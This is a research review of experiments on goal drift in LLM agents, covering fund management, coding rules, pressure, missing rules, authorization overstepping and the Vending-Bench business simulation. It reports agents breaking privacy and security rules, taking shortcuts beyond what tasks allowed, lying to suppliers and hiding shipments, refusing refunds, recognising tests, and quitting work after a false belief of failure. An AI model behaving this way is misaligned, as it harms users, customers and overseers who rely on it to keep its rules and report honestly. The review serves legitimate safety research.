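Swapping the models' records gave more direct evidence. GPT-4o mini drifted less when it continued a record that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written than when it continued its own. Claude 3.5 Sonnet bought some of the wrong stocks when it continued GPT-4o mini's record, which it had never done after its own. Most of the individual differences were again not statistically significant, and a large gap between the two models remained whichever record they continued.

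### Taking over from a weaker model

Menon and colleagues repeated the 30-quarter test with newer models, including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. They set profit as the goal and gave instructions even more explicit than the stronger ones in the original test. GPT-4o mini still drifted, but the newer models hardly did.

The team then gave each newer model the record of a run in which GPT-4o mini had drifted, and had it manage the fund for ten more quarters. Qwen3-235B and the version of Gemini 2.5 Flash without reasoning mostly carried on in the wrong direction. With reasoning, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually recognised the right goal but didn't fully return to it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini consistently returned to it, and GPT-5 mini needed the most explicit instructions to do so. In a harder version, the models took over after GPT-4o mini had spent 32 quarters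 on a temporary goal and ten more failing to switch back. Only GPT-5.1 consistently recovered within ten quarters.

All the models in the first takeover test continued the same run, so the results may partly reflect peculiarities of that record. The scores also need care. If *S* is the share of the budget in the right stocks and *M* the share in the wrong ones, Menon and colleagues' score is

0.5 − 0.5 × (S − M).

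An agent with 60% in the right stocks and 40% in the wrong ones scores 0.4, although it might score 0.2 on the original measure. If a new manager inherits $900 of the wrong stocks and puts the next $100 into the right ones, the score is still 0.9, even though everything the manager bought was correct. Several models behaved like this in the harder test, and Menon and colleagues count it as drift because the instructions covered the whole portfolio.

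Menon and colleagues found less inherited drift in a simulated emergency room, where the instructions told the agent to put insured patients ahead of uninsured ones. Messages and patient deaths gave it reasons to prioritize by medical need instead. The drift score is the share of insured-uninsured pairs that are in the wrong order. Two insured and two uninsured patients make four such pairs, so one mistake gives a score of 0.25. Nearly all the newer models returned to the rule after taking over from GPT-4o mini. Menon and colleagues think this is mainly because sorting a queue is simpler than managing a portfolio.

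### Coding agents that abandon only some rules

In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) tested whether drift depends on which value the instructions favour. They gave coding agents rules such as "skip a repeated security check to save time" or "keep user data identifiable so that analysts can use it". Each rule had an opposite version that favoured security or privacy. An agent completed 12 programming tasks in random order, and each task gave it one chance to follow or break the rule. In half of the experiments, the code contained comments with objections to the rule, some mild and some with warnings of serious consequences.

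The team ran each combination ten times. This table shows how often two of the three models broke the rule when the comments argued against it:

| The rule favoured | The comments favoured | GPT-5 mini | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usable data | Privacy | Nearly always | Often |
| Privacy | Usable data | Almost never | Almost never |
| Convenience | Security | More and more often | More and more often |
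| Security | Convenience | Rarely | Rarely |
| Efficiency | Security | In every run by the ninth task | Rarely |
| Security | Efficiency | Rarely | Rarely |

GPT-5 mini followed the efficiency rule at first, but by the ninth task it was breaking the rule in all ten runs. A second model, which looked for signs of clear intent, judged the violations deliberate. The third agent, Grok Code Fast 1, was an exception to the pattern. When comments argued for more usable data, it knowingly broke the privacy rule and told the user.

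Some of the rule-breaking was probably due to a lack of skill. GPT-5 mini and Grok Code Fast 1 broke the convenience rule more often as the tasks went on, even when there were no comments against it. But the judge found no sign that they had planned to break it, so they may have been unable to follow it. When there were no such comments, Haiku 4.5 rarely broke any rule.

The rising averages don't show that any single agent changed gradually. Each task was all or nothing, so a smooth curve could come from ten agents that each switched abruptly, at different tasks.

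### When the goal and the rule can't both be met

Saebo and colleagues' agents could always finish the task without breaking the rule. *Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure* (Jiang and Tang, 2026) included tasks where that was impossible. In one, an agent had to get a traveller to Tokyo by nine in the morning without flying, and the fastest train would arrive five hours late. When the request was urgent, the agent checked every train and then decided to book a flight as an exception. When it wasn't urgent, the agent explained that no permitted route existed and refused. Both versions had the same contradiction, so in this example the contradiction alone wasn't enough to make the agent break the rule.

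Jiang and Tang compared low and high pressure in several settings, including travel planning, web tasks and a medical scenario. They measured the average share of applicable rules that an agent followed at each step, and how often it achieved its goal. For impossible tasks, a well-explained refusal also counted as success.

| Model | Rules kept: low pressure | Rules kept: high pressure | Success: low pressure | Success: high pressure |
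|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 71.1% | 54.5% | 60.9% | 69.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.2% | 46.8% | 66.3% | 58.5% |
| Llama 3 70B | 43.1% | 39.7% | 48.1% | 50.0% |
| Qwen3 32B | 45.8% | 32.8% | 12.2% | 11.6% |
| Qwen3 8B | 42.6% | 32.2% | 13.1% | 9.2% |

One paper concludes that capable agents strategically give up safety to achieve their goals. GPT-4o's results fit this, but Gemini 2.5 Pro broke more rules and achieved less. Even under low pressure, every model failed more than a quarter of the checks, so pressure explains only part of the rule-breaking.

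The agents' written reasoning suggests that different models fail for different reasons. Jiang and Tang had GPT-4o rate, from 0 to 5, how strongly each agent argued that breaking a rule was justified. Qwen3 8B scored 1.6 and GPT-4o scored 4.6. They infer that small models mostly forget the rules, while capable ones remember them and make excuses for breaking them. But GPT-4o gave that highest score to its own reasoning, and Jiang and Tang acknowledge that a judge may favour reasoning like its own.

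Asking GPT-4o to check its plan for violations didn't help, since the share of rules it kept fell slightly further under pressure than it did without the check. Jiang and Tang also tried hiding signs of urgency and failure from the part of the agent that makes the plan. This cut Gemini 2.5 Pro's drop from 22.4 to 12.5 points, but GPT-4o's only from 16.6 to 14.6.

### When the agent can no longer see the rule

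An agent can also break a rule because the rule is no longer in its record. In *The Missing Boundary*, Ying, Wu and colleagues (2026) varied whether the rule stayed in the record separately from urgency. They tested five models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and DeepSeek V4 Flash, on jobs such as sorting a mailbox or migrating data. In some runs, they replaced the agent's record with a summary that kept the goal but left out what the agent was not allowed to do.

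No agent crossed a line when the environment offered no way to do so. Their published rates imply the following counts for the runs in which an unauthorised action was possible:

| | Rule still in the record | Rule missing |
|---|---|---|
| Low pressure | 13 of 150 runs (9%) | 74 of 150 (49%) |
| High pressure | 15 of 150 runs (10%) | 91 of 150 (61%) |

As long as the agent could see the rule, urgency made almost no difference. In ten further kinds of task, all of them urgent, agents broke the rule in 62% of runs when they couldn't see it and in none when they could. Summaries were safe if they included the rule. Most of these violations therefore happened because the agent had forgotten the rule, not because its goals conflicted, since an agent that doesn't know it needs approval isn't choosing speed over approval.

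Voroshilov (2026), in *Intent Drift at SME Scale*, found something similar when the rule was never written down. A DeepSeek model working for a fictional asset manager had to email quarterly updates only to existing clients who were professional investors and had agreed to receive marketing. A manager repeatedly complained that the updates were reaching too few people. The agent emailed ineligible people in 4 of 15 runs when its instructions included the conditions, and in 13 of 15 when it had only a vague job description.

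In ten runs without the complaints, the agent never widened its audience. In each run it still emailed one to five people whose duplicate records contradicted each other, but Voroshilov counts these cases as faults in the data rather than drift.

The complaints affected the agent's searches more than its emails. In all 15 runs with written conditions, the agent made at least one search that left out a condition, but it usually decided not to email the extra people. Scoring searches would therefore show drift in every run, while scoring emails would show it in about a quarter.

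The agent also dropped different conditions in different sets of records. In one set, it dropped the investor condition, which would have raised the audience from 14 to 94, although dropping consent would have raised it to 140. In another set, dropping the investor condition would have raised the audience only from 8 to 19, while dropping consent would have raised it to 140, and the agent dropped consent in all 15 runs.

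In the first set of records, the agent gave up 46 possible recipients to keep the consent condition. Voroshilov nevertheless concludes that the agent drops whichever condition it loses least by relaxing, regardless of its legal importance. The agent behaved more like the tenant who trades rent against commuting time, protecting consent until that meant losing too many recipients.

### Overstepping when nobody is pushing

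The complaints in Voroshilov's test came from a person, but a useful shortcut can tempt an agent even when no one says anything. In *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents*, Cao, Zeng and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models 648 tasks, each with a permitted route and a shortcut that went beyond what the task allowed. For example, an agent drafting a follow-up email might search a manager's mailbox for extra background.

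Claude Sonnet 4.6 overstepped its limits in 57% of runs, and five Qwen models did so in 43% to 61%, while all six completed over 90% of their tasks. Llama 4 Maverick overstepped in only 3% of runs, but it completed just 27% of its tasks, and an agent that does little has few chances to overstep. For 86% of the analysed tasks, at least one run succeeded without overstepping, so most of these tasks didn't require it.

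These rates don't show how often agents overstep in ordinary use. Cao and colleagues accepted a task automatically only if the agent took a forbidden shortcut in at least two of eight trial runs. Some limits were also unwritten professional norms, which an agent may not have known.

"Drift" here means taking even one forbidden action, so an agent that broke a rule immediately counts the same as one that did so later. Collecting unnecessary data was the most common violation and mostly happened in the first half of a run. Going beyond the requested task usually happened later, about 60% to 80% of the way through. This timing may partly reflect where the designers put the temptations.

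The newest OpenAI model in any of these experiments is GPT-5.6 Luna, so they don't cover the strongest models of late 2026.

### A ranking of values or random wandering?

GPT-5 mini abandoned only one of the security and efficiency rules. That looks more like a stable ranking of values overriding an instruction than random drift, which would break both rules about equally often. The fund managers also drifted unevenly, moving further from profit towards low emissions than the other way.

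Repeated runs are also evidence against randomness. Cao and colleagues ran each task four times per model. If Claude Sonnet 4.6 had an independent 57% chance of overstepping in every run, it would overstep at least once on about 97% of the tasks (1 − 0.43⁴). It did so on only 66%, and on those tasks it overstepped in about 86% of runs, so its behaviour depended much more on the task than on chance.

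The drift may have been lopsided because the arguments on one side were more convincing. Arike and colleagues say they can't tell whether differences between the messages or the models' preferences caused this. In the coding experiments, however, all three agents saw arguments from the same pool, and only Grok Code Fast 1 gave way on privacy. Differences between the models must therefore explain at least part of the pattern.

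The comments could also have changed an agent's beliefs without changing its values. After reading that a practice has caused legal trouble, an agent may reasonably conclude that its instructions are out of date and that the person who wrote them would now want something else. The agent would then be like the traveller who switched from Cardiff to Bangkok after hearing the weather forecast.

The emergency room results are harder to explain if strong values override instructions. Treating the sickest patients first is surely a strong value in most models, and deaths in the simulation reminded them of it. Yet most of the newer models kept putting insured patients first. Very explicit instructions may outweigh a model's values, or the value may have had less effect because the models recognised that the patients weren't real.

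Menon and colleagues also tested a direct contradiction without persuasion. The instructions set a profit goal, and a user message then told the agent to minimise emissions instead. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini followed the instructions in every run, while Gemini 2.5 Flash and the version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning mostly followed the user. Each of these agents was fairly consistent about which it followed. But the test was a poor predictor of which agents would drift. For example, Qwen3-235B usually followed the instructions here but readily inherited GPT-4o mini's drift.

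A stable ranking doesn't by itself explain why GPT-5 mini kept the efficiency rule at first and broke it later. The arguments against the rule may have accumulated. Suppose an agent gives a rule a weight of 10, and each comment against it adds 1.5 to the opposing weight. The agent will keep the rule through six comments and break it at the seventh, although its values never change. Alternatively, one early violation could make the next more likely because the agent copies its own code. To separate these explanations, an experimenter could show the agent all the comments at the first task. An agent that accumulates arguments would break the rule immediately. Copying couldn't explain that violation, because the agent would have no earlier code to copy.

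Inherited drift is easier to classify as path dependence, because the same model, with the same goal and the same stocks on offer, behaves differently depending on which agent's record it continues. None of these results shows a lasting preference change, because nobody tested whether the drift survived in a new conversation. The agents also had no reason to cycle, since the pressure on them was always in the same direction.

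### A control that removes the conflict

Most of these experiments compare agents under pressure with agents left alone. *AgentDecept* (2026), a benchmark for deceptive behaviour, does this systematically by pairing every pressure task with a clean version that keeps the original objective. Such comparisons show what pressure does, but the goals can still conflict in both versions. To find out whether conflict itself causes drift, an experimenter would have to keep the pressure and remove the conflict:

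| | The goals conflict | One choice serves both goals |
|---|---|---|
| Messages favour the other goal | Drift in some models | Not tested |
| No messages | Usually little drift | Not tested |

In the fund manager test, low-emission stocks could be made the most profitable for half of the agents. These agents would get the same instructions and the same messages about the importance of profit as the other half, for the same number of quarters, but they could satisfy both by buying low-emission stocks. The messages couldn't include complaints about poor returns, since those would be false for this group.

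Drift wouldn't show when one purchase serves both goals, so all the agents would then need to end with the same choices, in which the goals conflict. If the agents that had faced a conflict all along strayed further from their instructions, the conflict would be the likely cause. If both groups strayed equally, the messages alone could explain it. The experimenter should also remove the earlier purchases from half of the records before the final choices, because agents that had already given in might otherwise just repeat those purchases.

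The difference between the groups would also have to be larger than the difference between identical runs. *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition* (2026) applies this standard to agents whose underlying model has been replaced. It reruns the same agent in fresh sessions and treats any change smaller than the variation between those runs as noise.

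## Does behaviour become less consistent on longer tasks or in more capable models?

Two runs of an agent that start identically can end very differently, even if none of its goals conflict. The agent may misread a message in only one of them, and an early mistake can change the rest of the run. An observer who saw only the bad run might blame contradictory goals. To judge that explanation, we need to know how much of a system's error is random, and whether the random share grows on longer tasks or in more capable systems.

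### Bias and variance

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured this by giving a model the same question many times. Suppose several systems should all answer 0. Bias is the distance between a system's average answer and 0. Variance is the average squared distance between its answers and their own average. The mean squared error is then bias² + variance, and error-incoherence is the share of it that comes from variance:

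| Answers | Average | Bias² | Variance | Error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 2 | 2 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| 2 or −2, equally often | 0 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| 1 or 3, equally often | 2 | 4 | 1 | 5 | 0.2 |

The first two systems are equally wrong every time, but only the first is wrong in a consistent direction.

The same idea works for code. Suppose an agent's code always fails one of four tests. If it fails the same test in every run, its error-incoherence is 0. If it fails one at random in each run, the score is 0.75. In general, if an agent fails a test in a share *p* of its runs, its error-incoherence on that test is 1 − *p*. A failure that happens once in a hundred runs scores 0.99, so a high score doesn't mean a system is unreliable.

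### Longer reasoning and more variable errors

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family in summer 2025, usually with at least 30 attempts per question. The tasks included answering multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, fixing real software, and answering safety questions, such as how the model would respond to being disconnected. For the multiple-choice questions, they used a version of the formula that works with probabilities.

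For every model and task, error-incoherence was higher on questions where the models reasoned longer or the agents took more actions. It rose with length at nearly the same rate in small and large Qwen3 models, although the large ones gave more correct answers.

But models reason longer about harder questions, so difficulty might explain the trend. Hägele and colleagues therefore compared the longer half of the attempts at each question with the shorter half. The longer attempts were about as accurate, but their errors were substantially more variable.

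One critic argued that even this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of length, because a short argument may plausibly support only one or two of the possible answers, while a long one could support any of them. That difference would be a property of the question, regardless of who answered it.

The team also directly increased models' reasoning budgets. This slightly reduced error-incoherence for every model except Claude Sonnet 4, so extra reasoning probably doesn't make errors more variable by itself. Unusually long reasoning may be a sign that the model is unsure or having difficulty.

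### Random slips and a steady pull

Hägele and colleagues didn't test what causes the trend, but they suggest that variation usually builds up over a series of steps unless something corrects it. Suppose an agent tries to stay at 0 but slips one unit up or down at random at each step. After *n* steps, its variance is *n*. Now add a steady pull of 0.1 units per step in one direction:

| Steps | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
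|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 10 | 0.91 |
| 100 | 100 | 100 | 0.50 |
| 1,000 | 10,000 | 1,000 | 0.09 |

In this simple model, if a rival goal kept pulling an agent in one direction, the pull would be hard to notice at first but would eventually cause most of the error, so error-incoherence would fall on longer tasks. Hägele and colleagues found that it rose, which is what we would expect if the systematic part of the error stayed about the same size while random slips accumulated. However, their tasks didn't set a second goal against the first, so the result can't show what happens to an agent under that kind of pressure.

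If the agent without the pull corrected half of its deviation before each new slip, its variance would level off at about 1.33. The team also reduced variance by averaging groups of o4-mini's answers to science questions. Variance fell in inverse proportion to group size, and bias stayed the same. But an agent can't average its actions this way once it has sent an email or spent its money.

### Do larger models make more random errors?

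The effect of model size depended on the task. As Qwen3 models got larger, they became more accurate on all the general-knowledge questions. Their errors became less variable on easy questions and more variable on the hardest ones, though the trend on the hardest questions was noisy. Critics noted that in the Gemma 3 family, error-incoherence fell with size in four of five groups of questions and rose slightly in the hardest group.

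Hägele and colleagues also trained small models to imitate an optimiser, a program that searches for the lowest point of a function. The function was shaped like a long, narrow bowl, and the optimiser moved downhill in steps of equal length. The models learned to predict each step from the current position. The team then ran the models on their own predictions, so a mistake at one step changed the starting point of the next.

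Error-incoherence rose as the models took more steps. Larger models got closer to the lowest point, but they reduced bias faster than variance. For example, a small model might have a bias² of 8 and a variance of 2, and a larger one a bias² of 0.8 and a variance of 1. The larger model's total error is then 1.8 instead of 10, but its error-incoherence is 0.56 instead of 0.2.

Hägele and colleagues conclude that larger models learn the right objective faster than they learn to pursue it reliably over many steps. Critics object that the small models' bias came from a lack of skill, and so is weak evidence about whether a capable system would pursue a wrong goal. But the experiment shows that behaviour can become less consistent over a long task even when there is only one objective, and so no conflict between goals.

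A survey seems to show a clearer link between intelligence and incoherence. One group ranked AI models, humans, animals and organisations by intelligence, and another group ranked them by how coherently they behave. Those ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent. The rankings are impressions, though, and people may call an organisation incoherent simply because it pursues many goals at once.

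### Is this really incoherence?

Many critics objected to the name. A broken program that always gives the same wrong answer has an error-incoherence of 0, but few people would call it a coherent agent. A perfect rock-paper-scissors player varies its moves on purpose, and would look inconsistent to anyone who treated one move as correct. One member of the team agreed that the word "coherence" had caused confusion and said the team had studied only whether errors are consistent across repeated attempts. The team revised its text to say so.

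A second dispute is about what the score implies for safety. Hägele and colleagues suggest that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a goal nobody intended. A critic replied that a system with tiny errors could still be dangerous, even if its error was nearly all variance. One of the researchers answered that such a system would be safer than one with the same amount of bias, because its unintended goals would differ between runs and over time.

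Critics also worried about a system that behaves well during tests and pursues another goal later. The researcher said this would count as bias, since the system would consistently bring about an outcome nobody wanted. But that bias would appear in the measurements only if they included the system's behaviour after the tests.

Bias can also come from the training objective itself. Hägele and colleagues chose tasks with clear targets, and they don't think these targets were badly specified. But if developers do train a model on a poor objective, Hägele and colleagues expect the resulting bias to dominate as models improve, so they still consider badly chosen training goals a serious problem.

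Another critic thinks that the score lumps together failures with different causes:

- The agent loses track of something it read earlier.
- It never looks for information that it needs.
- It has the information but weighs its values badly, perhaps because two principles conflict.

To separate them, an experimenter could repeat the crucial information just before the decision, then give the agent an explicit chance to ask for more. Only failures that persisted after both changes would point to the agent's values. The critic expects few such failures, but nobody in this exchange had run the test. Ying and colleagues' experiments with missing rules fit that expectation, because the agents rarely broke a rule they could still see.

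Random variation, contradictory preferences and goal drift are therefore separate quantities, and an agent can have any one of them without the others:

| Agent | Do identical runs differ? | Does it have a preference cycle? | Does it leave its goal during a run? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mr. S., judging each offer alone | No | Yes | No, he returns to his old post |
| A student guessing at exam questions | Yes | No | No |
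| GPT-5 mini under the efficiency rule | Not by the ninth task | Not tested | Yes |

If we count each violation as an error, GPT-5 mini's error-incoherence on the ninth task was 0, because it had stopped following the rule in every run.

### A vending machine business that falls apart

The best-known examples of agents breaking down without a goal conflict come from a simulated business. In Backlund and Petersson (2025), in *Vending-Bench*, an agent starts with $500 and runs a vending machine that costs $2 a day. It emails suppliers, sets prices and tells an assistant program when to restock. Each part is easy, but a run can last 2,000 messages. Backlund and Petersson ran each model five times and added up its cash and unsold stock at the end:

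| | Average | Worst run |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $2,218 | $476 |
| o3-mini | $907 | $369 |
| One human, one run | $844 | $844 |
| GPT-4o | $335 | $266 |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the best average, but in its worst run it didn't sell a single item. Breakdowns usually began with a false belief about a delivery. A supplier gave an arrival date, the agent tried to restock that morning before the goods had come, and the assistant reported an error. The agents often treated this error as a crisis, whereas a person would have waited or checked again later.

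In one run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet decided to close the business, then reported the continuing $2 fee to the FBI as a cybercrime. o3-mini began describing its actions instead of carrying them out, and did so for about 1,300 messages. Most agents that went off course never recovered, but a few did. Gemini 2.0 Flash gave up early in one run, then noticed hundreds of messages later that an email about the delivery was dated after its attempt to restock. It then restocked the machine and made some sales.

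The agents' only assigned goal was to make money, so a conflict between assigned goals can't explain this. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused to continue because it mistakenly believed the business had failed, but to someone who saw only the end of the run, its preferences would seem to have changed.

### Did the agents run out of memory?

A full memory is the obvious possible explanation for less consistent behaviour on longer tasks. In *The Horizon Gap*, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) warn against confusing the number of steps in a task with the amount of text a model can consider at once, or with whether a system keeps information for later. The vending agents could see only about the last 30,000 tokens (short pieces of text) of their record, though they could also save notes.

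Backlund and Petersson compared the average day each model's sales stopped with the day this window filled up. Across nine models, the correlation was only 0.167. But that figure depends heavily on Gemini 2.0 Pro, which stopped selling on day 25 and would have filled its window only around day 111. Among the other eight models, the correlation is about 0.81.

Even the higher figure wouldn't show that a full window causes breakdowns, because an agent that uses more messages in each simulated day will both fill its window and break down on an earlier date. Other results count against a simple memory limit as the cause. Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept selling for an average of 51 days after its window had filled, while Claude 3.5 Haiku stopped 24 days before its window filled. GPT-4o mini also did worse with a larger window than with a smaller one.

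### How recent models do

Andon Labs, the company behind the test, now uses a harder version. Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* lasts a full simulated year and includes suppliers that cheat or go out of business, late deliveries and customers who demand refunds. It also gives agents better tools for notes and reminders, and scores only the money in the bank at the end. These are average balances from Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), published in September:

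| Model | Approximate balance after a year |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,500 |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,400 |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,200 |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,500 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,200 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | $5,400 |
| Grok 4.3 | $35 |

The best models keep using their tools at a steady rate all year, and Andon Labs found no sign that their performance declines, even though this version is longer and less forgiving than the original. So a long task doesn't have to end in breakdown. Better models and better tools may both have helped, but the published scores don't separate their effects.

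General ability doesn't guarantee a good result, either. According to 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese news report from November, Claude Fable 5.2 came 12th. It recognised the test and recalled details from the original paper. When a supplier went out of business or a customer complained, it treated the event as a possible trick. It also bargained weakly and placed orders too small to get wholesale prices. Its strategy was poor, but it didn't suffer the kind of collapse that ended many of the early runs.

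Agents still have a lot of room for improvement. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* page cites an Andon Labs estimate that a strong human strategy could earn about $63,000 in a year, roughly four times GPT-6 Astra's balance. In *AutoVend* (2026), a newer test in which agents manage a network of machines and pay for every restocking visit, four of five language-model agents did worse than a simple rule-based stock-control program.

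Some of the remaining problems are also far from random. Andon Labs caught Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 lying to suppliers. Grok 4.7 wrote in its notes that it would hide duplicate shipments as a policy. Claude Opus 5.5 considered joining price-fixing schemes about thirty times and declined every time, but it still refused to give customers refunds. The instructions tell agents that only their final bank balance counts, so this conduct may come from pursuing the stated goal too single-mindedly. That is closer to the bias that Hägele and colleagues expect from a badly chosen objective than to an industrial accident.
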